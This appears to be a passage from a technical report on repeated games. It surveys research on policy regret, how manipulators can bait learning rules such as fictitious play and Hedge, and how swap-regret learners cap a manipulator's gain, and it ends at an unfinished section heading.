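Comparing a learner with a constant action is a weak test in a repeated game, where good strategies often react to the partner. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) proposes repeated policy regret, which compares the learner with strategies that can respond to the history of play and change over time. Suppose two tit-for-tat players cooperate for 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each has an external regret of 200 but a repeated policy regret of only 2, because the best alternative, taking the partner's retaliation into account, is to cooperate until the last round and then defect.

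Liu and colleagues prove that a learner can't always keep this regret low without limits on both the comparison strategy and the partner. If the comparison strategy could change freely, it could be chosen in hindsight to guess every coin toss correctly, and no learner could match it. A comparison strategy with perfect recall could do the same by using the length of the history to look up the right guess. A partner with perfect recall can make the effects of an early move permanent. As with grim trigger, limiting the partner to a short memory doesn't prevent this, because the partner can store information in its own moves. In one of their examples, the partner chooses a response to the learner's first move and then repeats that response forever.

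They therefore assume that the influence of older events fades exponentially. If two histories share their last *L* rounds, the earlier rounds can change the probability of any action by a factor of at most 1/(1 − γ^(*L*+1)), where γ is less than 1. This excludes strict tit-for-tat, because an action that has positive probability after one history must have positive probability after every other. Tit-for-tat with occasional random errors can satisfy the assumption.

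The algorithms need more than this. One requires γ to be at most 1/8 in two-player games, which means the partner can barely react to past play. For example, a partner that defects 20% of the time after one history can defect at most about 23% of the time after any other. The algorithm also minimises only a simplified version of the regret, which measures what the learner could gain by changing its strategy in one round at a time.

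Another algorithm minimises the full regret and allows stronger reactions, but it requires the partner to have a fixed memory length, play every action with some minimum probability, and change its strategy slowly. The last condition limits the total change over the game, so it permits a few abrupt changes but not regular ones. It also permits a manipulator that baits the learner by one fixed rule, because such a partner never changes its strategy, however much its moves vary. If the rule meets the other conditions, the learner can eventually respond to it well, but this may take a long time. For a given amount of change, halving the permitted regret per round multiplies the required number of rounds by about sixteen.

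### Partners that adapt rationally

A learner might assume that the partner has good reasons for adapting as it does, rather than that its memory is limited. Loftin and Oliehoek sketch two versions of this assumption. In the first, the partner chooses the simplest of the best responses to its beliefs about the learner. In their example, a partner that is certain the learner will always play a₁ has no reason to use grim trigger, because always playing b₁ is simpler and earns as much. If the partner thinks a₁ and a₂ are equally likely, an adaptive strategy can be rational. In the second version, the partner reasons about the learner only to a limited depth, starting from the assumption that the learner doesn't adapt. Loftin and Oliehoek leave algorithms for both versions to future work.

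*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) shows that if both players use learning rules with low external regret, and a few recent moves have little effect on either rule, then both players also have low policy regret. Without such assumptions, a learner may be unable to keep both kinds of regret low, and the paper constructs a case in which any learner with low regret of one kind has high regret of the other. This result doesn't produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, because, as Liu and colleagues note, a player with low external regret in that game must end up defecting nearly all the time.

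A related approach considers populations whose members have low external regret and do well with one another. *Towards a Unifying Model of Rationality in Multiagent Systems* (2023) left open whether a single agent could learn to cooperate with any such partner. *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations* (Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok, 2024) shows that these two properties aren't enough, because the members might recognise one another by an arbitrary opening sequence of moves that a newcomer has no way to guess.

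Their solution lets the newcomer study records of members playing together. The newcomer imitates the members until play has settled into a good pattern, then commits to a strategy under which the partner doesn't gain by leaving that pattern for something worse. This needs far fewer records than imitating a member for the whole game. But they define success using equilibria of the one-round game, so mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma counts as success.

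None of these rationality assumptions guarantees that a partner is trustworthy. Loftin and Oliehoek's rational partner adapts to pursue a goal it shares with the learner, so it has no motive to manipulate. When the players' interests differ, it can be rational to bait a learner that trusts too quickly.

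## Baiting a learner that relies on past moves

Ahmadi and colleagues calculate exactly how much a manipulator can earn by baiting a learner that responds only to how often its partner has made each move. They do this for such count-based learners in general and for fictitious play in particular, in which the learner best-responds to its whole tally of past moves.

### What counts as deception

Ahmadi and colleagues define a non-deceptive player as one that announces and follows a mixed strategy, which gives each move a fixed probability. Such a player can still surprise its opponent in any single round. They regard this as unpredictability, not deception, because the opponent is right about the probabilities. A stricter definition that required the player to announce each move in advance would also make a poor benchmark, because that player would always lose in many zero-sum games, where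 one player's gain is the other's loss.

If the manipulator's Stackelberg value is V per round, its deception bonus over T rounds is

max [*u*(*a*₁, *b*₁) + … + *u*(*a*_T, *b*_T)] − T × V

where *u* is the manipulator's payoff, the *a*'s are its moves, each *b* is the learner's response to the moves before it, and the maximum is over all sequences of moves. The bonus depends on the learner as well as the game.

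Ahmadi and colleagues' definition of deception differs from ordinary usage, as bluffing in poker shows. In Kuhn poker, a three-card version of the game, a good player sometimes bets on the worst card to pass off a weak hand as a strong one. This isn't deception by their definition if the opponent knows how often the player bluffs. Their model has no hidden cards, so it can represent a false belief about how often a player bluffs but not about which card the player holds. For example, if a player bets only on strong cards for an hour and then starts bluffing, the opponent's tally of past bets gives the wrong rate.

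The pool shark fits the definition well, since nobody would bet against a shark who announced the plan. But the definition is based only on a player's moves, not on motives. A player who loses the early games honestly and then improves leaves the same record as the shark, and isn't following a fixed strategy either. The same is true of a tit-for-tat player's strategy, which isn't fixed even if the player openly explains its rule. The definition is more useful as a baseline for measuring profit than as a test of honesty.

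### Profiting from the order of moves

One of Ahmadi and colleagues' examples amounts to a guessing game. The manipulator shows heads or tails, and the learner guesses which or passes (the learner's payoff comes first in each cell):

| | Manipulator shows heads | Manipulator shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Learner guesses heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Learner guesses tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| **Learner passes** | ε, 0 | ε, 0 |

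Here ε is a positive amount so small that it never adds up to a whole point during the game. The manipulator's best announced mixture is to show heads and tails with equal probability, in which case the learner passes and the manipulator earns 0. If the mixture clearly favoured one side, the learner would guess that side and the manipulator would lose on average.

Against a learner that best-responds to its tally, the manipulator can simply alternate:

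| Round | Tally before the round (heads–tails) | Learner | Manipulator | Manipulator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–0 | guesses heads | tails | 1 |
| 2 | 0–1 | guesses tails | heads | 1 |
| 3 | 1–1 | passes | tails | 0 |
| 4 | 1–2 | guesses tails | heads | 1 |
| 5 | 2–2 | passes | tails | 0 |
| 6 | 2–3 | guesses tails | heads | 1 |

In round 1 the learner has no record and takes the first option on its list. After that, it passes when the counts are level and guesses tails when tails is one ahead, which is when the manipulator shows heads. The manipulator gains a point in round 1 and in every even-numbered round, so it has 51 points after 100 rounds.

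Heads and tails come up equally often, as they would under the announced mixture that earns 0. All the profit comes from the order of the moves, which the tally doesn't record. A learner that kept separate tallies of what follows heads and what follows tails would guess correctly from round 4. But a manipulator that knew about the extra tallies could work out each guess in advance and show the other side. The underlying weakness is that the learner's next move is predictable.

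A long memory doesn't remove this weakness. Munoz de Cote and Jennings (2010), in *Planning Against Fictitious Players in Repeated Normal Form Games*, studied a similar zero-sum game:

| | Manipulator plays 1 | Manipulator plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Learner plays 1** | 1, −1 | −2, 2 |
| **Learner plays 2** | −2, 2 | 2, −2 |

The learner prefers action 1 if it estimates that the manipulator will play 1 more than 4/7 of the time, and action 2 if its estimate is lower. Once 1s make up exactly 4/7 of the tally, any seven moves with four 1s and three 2s restore that share, so the manipulator only has to choose their order. The order 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1 earns the manipulator an average of 12.5 points per cycle, or about 1.8 a round, if the learner chooses at random when it is indifferent. Announcing a 4/7 chance of playing 1 would earn only 2/7 of a point a round.

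Baiting works just as well after a million rounds. By then a single move hardly changes the learner's estimate, but the estimate keeps crossing 4/7, and the learner switches its action each time. Munoz de Cote and Jennings trace the problem to this sudden switch. Updating beliefs slowly therefore protects a learner only if its behaviour also changes slowly.

### How large the bonus can be

In the guessing game, the bonus grows in proportion to the number of rounds, although no payoff is larger than 1. If payoffs can be large, the bonus has no upper limit. Suppose the manipulator has a third move, a strike, which takes 1,000 points from the learner if the learner passes and does nothing otherwise. The manipulator plays tails, heads and then strike. The counts of heads and tails are equal in round 3, so the learner passes and loses 1,000. If the manipulator had to announce its strategy, it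 would earn almost nothing, because it could strike only rarely enough to keep passing worthwhile for the learner.

The learner makes this mistake because it has never seen a strike and so gives the possibility no weight. Starting its tally with one imaginary strike would stop it from ever passing. This would prevent the large loss, but the learner would still steadily lose single points.

The bonus is zero if the learner has a dominant action, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But a counting learner is safe from baiting there only because it always defects, so it never cooperates with an honest partner either.

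A manipulator sometimes has to give up an immediate gain to do well. In another of Ahmadi and colleagues' games, the manipulator can give or take, and taking always gets it more points in the current round. If it always takes, the learner is cautious and the manipulator gets 1 point a round. If it alternates, each gift leads the learner to trust it in the next round, when taking gets it many more points, say 10. It then averages 5 points a round. This example shows the benefit of planning ahead but not of deception, because the manipulator could also average almost 5 by announcing that it would give slightly more than half the time.

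The trust game from earlier in this report has the same feature, and it shows how little a low bonus may say about the harm to the learner. Suppose the manipulator cooperates for 50 rounds and then defects for 49, against the counting learner that starts with one imaginary defection:

| Manipulator's behaviour over 99 rounds | Manipulator's total | Learner's total |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 97 | 97 |
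| Cooperates 50 times, then defects 49 times | 146 | −1 |
| Announces that it will cooperate slightly more than half the time | just under 148.5 | just above 0 |

No other sequence earns the manipulator more than 146, so there is no deception bonus. Yet baiting earns it 50% more than honest cooperation and leaves the learner with nothing. This doesn't show up against the benchmark because a manipulator that can publicly commit itself can take nearly all the gains without deceiving anyone.

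### Finding the best bait

Trying every sequence of moves is impractical in all but the shortest games. With two moves and 100 rounds, there are about 10³⁰ sequences. Ahmadi and colleagues instead use dynamic programming, which solves short versions of the problem and builds on the answers. For each possible tally, the program stores the highest total the manipulator could have earned in reaching it. In the guessing game, for example, a tally of one heads and one tails can come from either order. Heads then tails earns −1 + 1 = 0, and tails then heads earns 1 + 1 = 2, so the program keeps 2 and discards the other order. This is safe because the learner's later moves depend only on the tally.

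Over 100 rounds, there are only 5,151 tallies to consider with two moves, but about 47 trillion with ten.

If the learner counts only the last *m* rounds, the program must track the order of those rounds, because the order determines which move drops out of the tally next. With two moves, a memory of five rounds has 32 possible records, and a memory of thirty has about a billion. In a game with few moves, a long but limited memory can therefore make exact planning harder than an unlimited one.

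A manipulator that will accept less than the maximum payoff can avoid much of this computation. One method divides the game into blocks of *m* rounds, so that the learner's behaviour in any block depends only on the manipulator's moves in that block and the one before. If payoffs are never negative, either the odd-numbered or the even-numbered blocks must provide at least half of the maximum total payoff. The manipulator can therefore guarantee itself at least half the maximum by using every other block as bait and collecting its profit in the blocks between. The computing time grows much more slowly with *m* than the exact method's.

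Another method looks for the best repeating cycle. The program links each possible record of the last *m* moves to the records that could follow it, scores each link by the payoff from that next move, and finds the loop with the highest average. A manipulator that repeats this loop falls short of the best plan by at most a fixed number of points, however long the game lasts. With two moves, a memory of three rounds and payoffs between 0 and 5, the total shortfall is at most 135 points. In Munoz de Cote and Jennings's game, repeating 1, 1, 2 against a learner with a memory of two rounds earns the manipulator 2 points in every round, the highest payoff in the table.

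Short cycles don't always work against a learner with unlimited memory. Ahmadi and colleagues built a game in which the manipulator has five moves and must play 12,900 rounds, earning nothing, before it can collect a single large prize. A learner would be wrong to treat even a record that long as proof of good faith.

People can find profitable cycles without a computer. In *Rage Against the Machines* (Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues, 2008), volunteers played 40 rounds of a market game against simple learning programs. Each side chose how much to produce, and a larger total lowered the price. One program always chose the most profitable response to the volunteer's last quantity. The best fixed quantity against it, 54, earned 1,458 points a round. One volunteer averaged 1,520 by repeating the quantities 108, 70, 54 and 42, while the best possible cycle would have averaged 1,522. Producing 108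 flooded the market and lost the volunteer 108 points, but the program then produced almost nothing in the next round, when the volunteer earned about 2,660.

The volunteers also exploited fictitious play, but more gradually, and that program earned more than any other. The volunteers could not exploit a program that copied whichever side had earned more in the previous round. The copying program did better than its human opponents on average, but both sides' profits fell over time because it copied aggressive play.

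### Manipulating an unfamiliar learner

Keeping its rule secret gives a learner only limited protection. Suppose the manipulator knows that the rule is one of ten, each with a memory of five rounds. If the rules involve no randomness, the manipulator can find a series of moves that would draw different responses from two of them, play it, and rule out at least one. By repeating this, it can find the right rule in on the order of fifty rounds.

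Ahmadi and colleagues treat baiting a learner that randomises as a choice among slot machines with unknown payouts. The manipulator works out the best bait for each rule the learner might be following, tries these baits in turn, and increasingly uses the ones that work. This guarantees it about half of what it could have earned by knowing the rule, minus a loss from learning that shrinks towards zero per round as the game goes on. The proof assumes that the manipulator has a blank move, worth nothing to either player, which it can repeat to clear the learner's memory.

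*Winning Without Observing Payoffs* (Blum and Dutz, 2024) gives the manipulator even less information. The manipulator sees its opponent's moves but no payoffs, and it doesn't know which moves beat which. The games are symmetric and zero-sum, like rock-paper-scissors, and every move beats at least one other and loses to at least one other. Since the opponent knows the rules, the manipulator can work them out from how the opponent reacts.

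The simplest opponent best-responds to the manipulator's last move. The manipulator plays each action once, and the opponent's next move shows what beats it. In rock-paper-scissors, the manipulator then wins every round from the fifth onwards. Other opponents take longer:

| Opponent's rule | How the manipulator exploits it | Rounds it may fail to win |
|---|---|---|
| Win-stay lose-shift: repeats a winning action, and otherwise moves to the next in a fixed order | Learns the order, then repeats each action until the opponent stays with a reply, which shows that the reply beats it | At most 13 with three actions, 181 with ten |
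| Gambler's fallacy: prepares for the action that the manipulator has played least | Never plays that action again, and keeps beating the reply to it | At most 8 with three actions, 29 with ten |
| Fictitious play | Plays each new action often enough to outweigh the whole earlier record, then predicts the opponent's choices | Up to 14 with three actions and 29,525 with ten to learn what beats what, plus some later errors |

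A long memory does slow the manipulator down in the last case. If the opponent counted only the most recent *r* rounds, repeating each action *r* times would be enough.

Blum and Dutz's results cover only opponents that don't randomise and games that leave no room for cooperation. An opponent that always plays the same action never reveals what would beat it. The manipulator also can't tell an opponent that picks the best reply from one that picks the worst reply in a game with wins and losses reversed.

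The Gift Exchange game does allow manipulation. In *The Gift Exchange Game* (Damer, Gini and Rosenschein, 2019), two players take turns choosing a point on a circle of radius 1, and each player receives one of the coordinates. A player can keep 1 and give 0, or split the gain so that each gets about 0.71. The manipulator follows a steady rule that rewards generous gifts and punishes small ones, rather than switching from friendly to hostile play. It sets the rule so that the learner's best response is to give it, say, 0.9 a turn and keep about 0.44.

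Against a learner that already knows its best response, the manipulator can push its demand as close to 1 as it likes. A learner that has to find its best response by trial and error takes longer to do so when the demand is greedier. Damer and colleagues searched by computer for the most profitable rules and found that more patient manipulators did best with greedier and more punitive rules. Slow learning therefore moderates an impatient manipulator's demands but gives little protection against a patient one.

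### What computational difficulty protects against

Ahmadi and colleagues prove that finding a good bait against fictitious play is NP-hard, even in zero-sum games. A fast method that worked for every game would also give fast solutions to a large family of problems that most computer scientists believe have none. The result also covers approximate answers, including any plan guaranteed to earn a fixed percentage of the maximum.

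The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a game. The goal of the puzzle is to determine whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies a list of conditions. In the game, each of the manipulator's moves sets one variable to true or false. The learner takes the action that exposes it to a huge loss only if the manipulator's earlier moves set every variable once and satisfy every condition. A manipulator that could always find the winning bait could therefore solve the puzzle.

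This gives little protection in small games, because the number of moves in the proof grows with the puzzle. With a fixed number of moves, the dynamic program's running time grows only as a power of the number of rounds. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) notes that an earlier hardness result for fictitious play needed a learner with as many actions as rounds. Ahmadi and colleagues' learner has more actions than rounds. The 2025 paper proves a similar result for the low-regret rule Hedge without requiring so many actions.

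*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) extends the Hedge result to a broad class of learners that rarely choose actions with poor past payoffs. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis stress that this extension concerns the worst case, in games built for the proof. They leave open how much easier small random changes to the payoffs would make the problem.

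A manipulator can profit without finding the best bait. In a zero-sum game, if it can predict the learner's next move, it can play the best reply each round. It then earns at least as much as it would from its best announced strategy, and often more, without planning ahead. The difficulty of finding the best bait can also work against the learner's designer. The most a manipulator can win in a zero-sum game is also the most the learner can lose, so the designer has no fast general way to calculate the learner's worst-case loss.

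### Deception in random games

Ahmadi and colleagues estimated the typical bonus by drawing payoffs at random between −1 and 1 and calculating the best bait against fictitious play, with 500 trials for each combination of settings. In zero-sum games, the average bonus was large and rose with the number of actions. In general-sum games, where they drew the two players' payoffs independently, it was consistently low and changed little as they added actions. In both kinds of game, the bonus grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds.

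Their explanation is that a larger zero-sum game is more likely to offer the manipulator a very good reply to each of the learner's predictable moves. A larger general-sum game is also more likely to contain an outcome that suits both players, so the manipulator has less to gain from deception.

This only weakly reassures designers of cooperative agents, because few random games pose the problem those agents face. If both players' payoffs in a two-action game are independent random draws, the chance of a Prisoner's Dilemma is 1 in 144. Even then the bonus would be zero, because fictitious play always defects in that game. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about learners that can cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma, such as those that track how a partner reacts to them.

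The bonus measures baiting against the best announced strategy, which in the trust game already leaves the learner with almost nothing. So the low average also doesn't show that honest cooperation earns as much as baiting. These designers would learn more from an experiment that compares the best bait with steady cooperation in games with a real temptation to betray.

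## Learning rules that cap a manipulator's gain

Fictitious play is easy to bait because a manipulator can predict its next move exactly. A learner is harder to exploit if it randomises and keeps its external regret low whatever its partner does. In zero-sum games, low external regret is enough to make baiting unprofitable in the long run. In other games the learner needs low swap regret, a stricter condition that limits a manipulator to about its Stackelberg value, the most it could earn by announcing a fixed strategy.

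### No-regret and mean-based rules

A learning rule is no-regret if, against every possible partner, its expected external regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the regret per round shrinks towards zero. No deterministic rule achieves this because, as Hartline (2026) explains in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, a predictable choice can earn 0 in every round while every other action earns 1. The learner then earns nothing, although some single action would have earned at least half a point per round on average. Hedge avoids this by choosing at random, with higher probabilities for actions that have earned more.

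Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) prove in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that, in a zero-sum game, a manipulator can't average more than its Stackelberg value against a no-regret learner in the long run. In the guessing game from the previous section, alternating heads and tails for 10,000 rounds earns 5,001 points against fictitious play, but no plan can be expected to earn more than about 300 against Hedge.

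How much a manipulator can still take depends on how fast the learner adjusts. Hedge has a step size η, which sets how strongly each payoff shifts its probabilities. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis distinguish two sources of profit in zero-sum games. A slow learner takes a long time to abandon bad actions, which is worth on the order of 1/η points to the manipulator. A fast learner swings further after each round, always in reply to moves already made, and a manipulator that keeps changing can gain on the order of η*T* points over *T* rounds. Leaving aside constants that depend on the game, the amounts over 10,000 rounds are:

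| Step size η | Gain from slow learning | Gain from fast swings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1,000 |

*No Coin Left Behind* (2026) gives explicit strategies that force a loss on the order of the larger amount. The middle setting limits both, and the loss per round then shrinks as the game gets longer.

Hedge is also mean-based, meaning it rarely plays an action whose total payoff so far is well behind another's. Formally, for some small number γ, whenever an action trails another by more than γ*T* points, the learner plays it with probability at most γ. Many standard no-regret rules have this property, which leaves them open to manipulation outside zero-sum games.

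### A favourite action and its lag

A manipulator can get almost its Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner if none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated. In Deng and colleagues' strategy, the manipulator plays its Stackelberg mixture in every round, adjusted slightly so that the response it wants is strictly the learner's best. Any other response then lowers the learner's expected payoff by at least a fixed amount, so the share of rounds in which a no-regret learner chooses one must approach zero as the number of rounds grows.

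Whether the manipulator can earn more by switching depends on the learner's options. It can't if the learner has two actions. With three or more, there are games in which it can do much better against any mean-based learner. Here is Deng and colleagues' example, with 0.1 in place of a very small positive number (the learner's payoff comes first):

| | Manipulator plays Top | Manipulator plays Bottom |
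|---|---|---|
| **Learner plays Left** | 0.1, 0 | −1, 0 |
| **Learner plays Middle** | −1, −2 | 1, −2 |
| **Learner plays Right** | 0, −2 | 0, 2 |

The manipulator's Stackelberg value is 0. If it announces that it will play Bottom more than half the time, the learner plays Middle and the manipulator loses 2 a round. If it announces Bottom half the time or less, its average payoff is at most 0 however the learner responds.

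Suppose instead that it plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500, against a learner that always plays the action with the highest total:

| Rounds | Manipulator plays | Learner plays | Totals at the end (Left, Middle, Right) | Manipulator earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 50, −500, 0 | 0 |
| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0, −450, 0 | 0 |
| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | −450, 0, 0 | about 900 |

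The first phase makes Left the learner's favourite and puts Middle 500 points down. Middle is the best response to Bottom, but its total takes the whole second phase to recover. Left loses its small lead 50 rounds into that phase, and the learner moves to Right, the only action that ever gives the manipulator a positive payoff. Hedge and other mean-based rules shift more gradually, but the same plan works against them.

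Left matters because it lets the manipulator get through the first phase without losing points. If the learner had only Middle and Right, it would play Right throughout. The manipulator would lose 2 points a round during the first phase and win them back during the second, finishing on 0, its Stackelberg value.

### Swap regret

The learner in this example has almost no external regret. It gained 50 points on Left and then lost them, and no single action would have earned more than 0 over the whole game. But it spent 450 rounds playing Right against Bottom, when Middle would have earned a point in each of those rounds.

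Swap regret detects this mistake. It is the most the learner could have gained in hindsight by replacing each of its actions, wherever it occurred, with another. Each action can have a different replacement, whereas external regret replaces them all with the same action. Here the learner would keep Left and replace Right with Middle, so its swap regret is 450. Both measures, unlike policy regret, hold the partner's moves fixed.

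If a learner has only two actions, A and B, low external regret implies low swap regret. Replacing B with A wherever B occurs means playing A throughout, and external regret already includes that comparison. Two-action learners with low external regret are therefore safe from plans that beat the Stackelberg value.

Low swap regret caps the manipulator's gain in every finite game of this kind. The proof sorts the rounds by what the learner played. In the rounds where it played Right, low swap regret means that Right must have been close to a best response to the manipulator's mix of moves. The manipulator could therefore have announced that mix and got roughly the same response, so its average in those rounds can't be much above its Stackelberg value. The same holds for every other action and so for the whole game, which means the deception bonus per round shrinks towards zero.

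In the example, Right is a best response only if the manipulator plays Top at least half the time, and then the manipulator earns nothing from Right on average. Hartline describes how the attack fails in practice. A learner with low swap regret judges each action by what happened while it was playing that action. When the learner moves from Left to Right, it starts a new record for Right, in which Middle immediately looks better than Right because the 500 points that Middle lost earlier are in the record for Left.

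Blum and Mansour devised a general way to build such a learner. The learner runs one copy of a no-regret rule for each action and, in every round, draws one copy at random to choose the move. It sets the odds so that the chance of drawing an action's copy equals the chance of playing that action. Each copy learns mainly from the rounds in which the learner plays its action. Dividing the experience among the copies slows learning. Under the bounds Hartline gives, a learner with ten actions needs about ten times as many rounds to guarantee the same level of swap regret as of external regret.

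A designer who wants the cap to hold in every game needs a learner with low swap regret. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows how to construct, for any learner that doesn't keep its swap regret low, a game in which a manipulator beats its Stackelberg value by at least half the learner's swap regret. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) describes two further advantages of low swap regret. First, if a manipulator can bring about a long-run pattern of play against a learner with low swap regret, it can bring about the same pattern against every other no-regret learner, so choosing low swap regret can only reduce the manipulator's options. Second, no other rule does at least as well in the long run against every possible partner and better against some. Hedge lacks this second advantage. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games*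 (2024) gives a game, again with three actions for the learner, in which another rule does at least as well as Hedge against every partner and better against some.

### Adapting quickly under the cap

Quick adaptation does not protect a learner from manipulation as low swap regret does. *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos, 2026) considers online gradient ascent, which shifts the learner's probabilities after each round towards whatever would have paid more. This rule has low external regret on every stretch of the game, however the partner behaves, so it adjusts well to changes. But in a game with three actions for each player, a manipulator that switches whenever the learner has put all its probability on one action earns 1/2 per round, more than its Stackelberg value of 1/3.

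A learner can cap a manipulator's gain and still respond reasonably to genuine change. Fikioris and colleagues' own rule forecasts the consequences of the partner's next move and best-responds to the forecast. It keeps the forecasts accurate on average within each group of rounds in which the learner gave the same response, which prevents manipulation for the reason given above. If the partner plays a fixed mixture and switches to a new one only a few times, the learner's regret on each stretch is on the order of √*T*, even if it isn't told when the switches happen. Over 10,000 rounds that is on the order of 100 points, multiplied by constants that depend on the game. A partner that reforms for only twenty rounds may therefore get no useful response. The rule also requires the learner to see what each of its actions would have earned, which is often impossible outside a simple game.

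Fikioris and colleagues designed this rule for players with limited budgets, such as bidders in advertising auctions. A learner with a budget can't guarantee low regret against every sequence, because it can't know whether to spend now or save for better opportunities. The rule still caps a manipulator's gain, but only relative to a Stackelberg value that accounts for the budgets.

The guarantee can also fail when several learners face one manipulator. In an example from *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026), two learners each try to match the manipulator's choice of 0 or 1, and the manipulator earns a point when the learners' choices differ. If the manipulator alternates, both learners stay close to even odds and differ about half the time. If it draws its choices at random from a fixed mixture, one number gets ahead by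 chance, both learners lean towards it, and they differ less often. The proof guarantees an advantage from alternating of only about 0.00001 points a round, but the advantage doesn't disappear in longer games. Collina and colleagues give rules that prevent this if all the learners adopt them. The rules require computing a Nash equilibrium in every round, and the researchers show that a fast method is unlikely to exist for games in general.

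According to *Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability* (2026), keeping full swap regret low is computationally intractable in games with hidden information or several moves per round, but keeping a weaker version called profile swap regret low is tractable and still prevents manipulation. Some special cases are much easier. *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (2026) reports that in a repeated first-price auction with one bidder, any no-regret rule based on gradients resists manipulation if it represents bids in the right way.

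### Whether secrecy helps

The attack on mean-based learners requires little knowledge of the learner's rule, since the same switch from Top to Bottom works against all of them, but the manipulator must know the learner's payoffs. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) proves that if a manipulator knows its own payoffs and that the learner is no-regret, but doesn't know the learner's payoffs, no method guarantees it even its Stackelberg value against every such learner.

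Their proof uses a bluff. Suppose the manipulator's payoffs are:

| | Manipulator plays A | Manipulator plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Learner plays X** | 0 | 1 |
| **Learner plays Y** | 0 | 0.1 |

The learner may be a stubborn type, which always earns more from Y, or a matching type, which earns 1 by answering A with X or B with Y, and 0 otherwise. Against the stubborn type, the manipulator's best plan is to play B every time, which earns it 0.1 a round. Against the matching type, the manipulator could announce that it will play A just over half the time. The learner would then play X, and both players would earn about 1/2 a round.

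But a matching learner can pretend to be stubborn by always playing Y. Any manipulator that does well against stubborn learners will then settle on B, and the matching learner earns 1 a round instead of 1/2. The bluff causes it no regret, because Y is its best response to B. If the manipulator plays A too often, the learner switches to an ordinary no-regret rule.

This improves on the swap-regret cap because it keeps the manipulator well below its Stackelberg value. But the theorem uses a different learner for each manipulator, designed with knowledge of that manipulator's payoffs and how quickly its method converges, so it doesn't provide a rule that would work against manipulators in general.

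Zhang and colleagues also show what the manipulator must know for the attack to work again. It needs a good estimate of how the learner would respond to each mixture, and must get it in a small enough share of the game. It can then play a slightly cautious version of its Stackelberg mixture. If the learner has two actions and always shifts towards the one that would have had the higher payoff in the last round, the manipulator can repeatedly halve the range of mixtures to find the point where the learner starts shifting towards the other action. When both players have two actions, ten trials narrow the range to about a thousandth of its original width. If the learner uses a known updating formula with known step sizes, the manipulator can work out the learner's payoffs from how its probabilities move, even when the learner adds random noise. Both methods assume that the manipulator sees the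 learner's probabilities, which it usually would not.

Zhang and colleagues contrast their theorem with earlier work by Brown and colleagues, who found that a manipulator can learn to steer a learner that has low regret on every stretch of the game. Such a learner has to respond well to each mixture the manipulator tries, so it can't keep acting as if its payoffs were different, and its fast adaptation reveals them. Hiding the payoffs is also unrealistic in games like the trust game, where the learner obviously wants its partner to cooperate.

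The difficulty of computing the best plan adds little protection. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* proves that this is hard even against a Hedge learner that changes very slowly, and Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis's hardness result allows the manipulator to randomise. But both results concern the hardest games, and in Deng and colleagues' example the manipulator only has to switch once.

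### An unfair bargain under the cap

The main objection to these rules is that the Stackelberg value may itself be a bad deal for the learner. In the trust game, a partner that openly cooperates 51% of the time leaves the learner only 0.02 a round. A no-regret learner has to accept, because staying out would add 0.02 to its regret every round. It would accept the same terms even from a partner that would still do well if it cooperated every time.

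The cap doesn't even rule out baiting in this game. When the partner cooperated for 50 rounds and then defected for 49, the learner finished on −1, but its swap regret was only 3 points. It would have gained 2 by trusting in the two rounds it sat out, and 1 by staying out of all the others. Low swap regret means that baiting can't earn the manipulator much more than an open demand would, which gives the learner little protection in games where an open demand already takes nearly everything.

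In the Prisoner's Dilemma, low external regret leads to almost constant defection, so these learners give a manipulator no trust to exploit. But they also defect against partners that would have cooperated for as long as the learners did. A bully commits openly to an unfair strategy. To resist it, a learner must sometimes refuse an offer that is better than nothing, and a no-regret rule doesn't allow the learner to keep refusing.

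## Posing as a harmless partner, and detecting the pose

A learner that chooses among known types of partner can adapt after one or two moves. A manipulator can exploit that speed by imitating a type that the learner treats leniently. An early study, *Deception in Finitely Repeated Security Games* (2019), considers a defender that learns from past attacks, and an attacker that plans its attacks partly to mislead the defender. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), in *ℵ-IPOMDP*, work through a bargaining game in which such an imitation succeeds, then test a defence for learners that can't work out what the manipulator is doing. (The name, read "aleph-IPOMDP", comes from the interactive partially observable Markov decision process, a framework for agents that plan while holding beliefs about one another.)

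### Depth of mentalising

An agent's depth of mentalising is the number of layers in its reasoning about other agents. A level −1 agent has no model of its partner and only reacts to events. A level-0 agent assumes that its partner is at level −1 and infers the partner's preferences from its moves. A level-1 agent assumes that its partner is at level 0 and tracks that partner's current beliefs, so it can choose moves that change them. In general, a level-*k* agent models its partner as a level-(*k* − 1) agent.

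A level-0 learner can't represent a level-1 partner, because the partner plans by simulating the learner. To predict the plan, the learner would need a model of the partner that contained a model of the learner, including the learner's model of the partner, and so on without end. A learner that stops at some depth reaches a higher level, but a partner one level above that can still simulate it.

A designer can add an imitator to the learner's list of types by hand, but the learner still couldn't tell a perfect imitator from the type it imitates, as the earlier example with a 10% chance of an imitator showed.

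### What makes a policy deceptive

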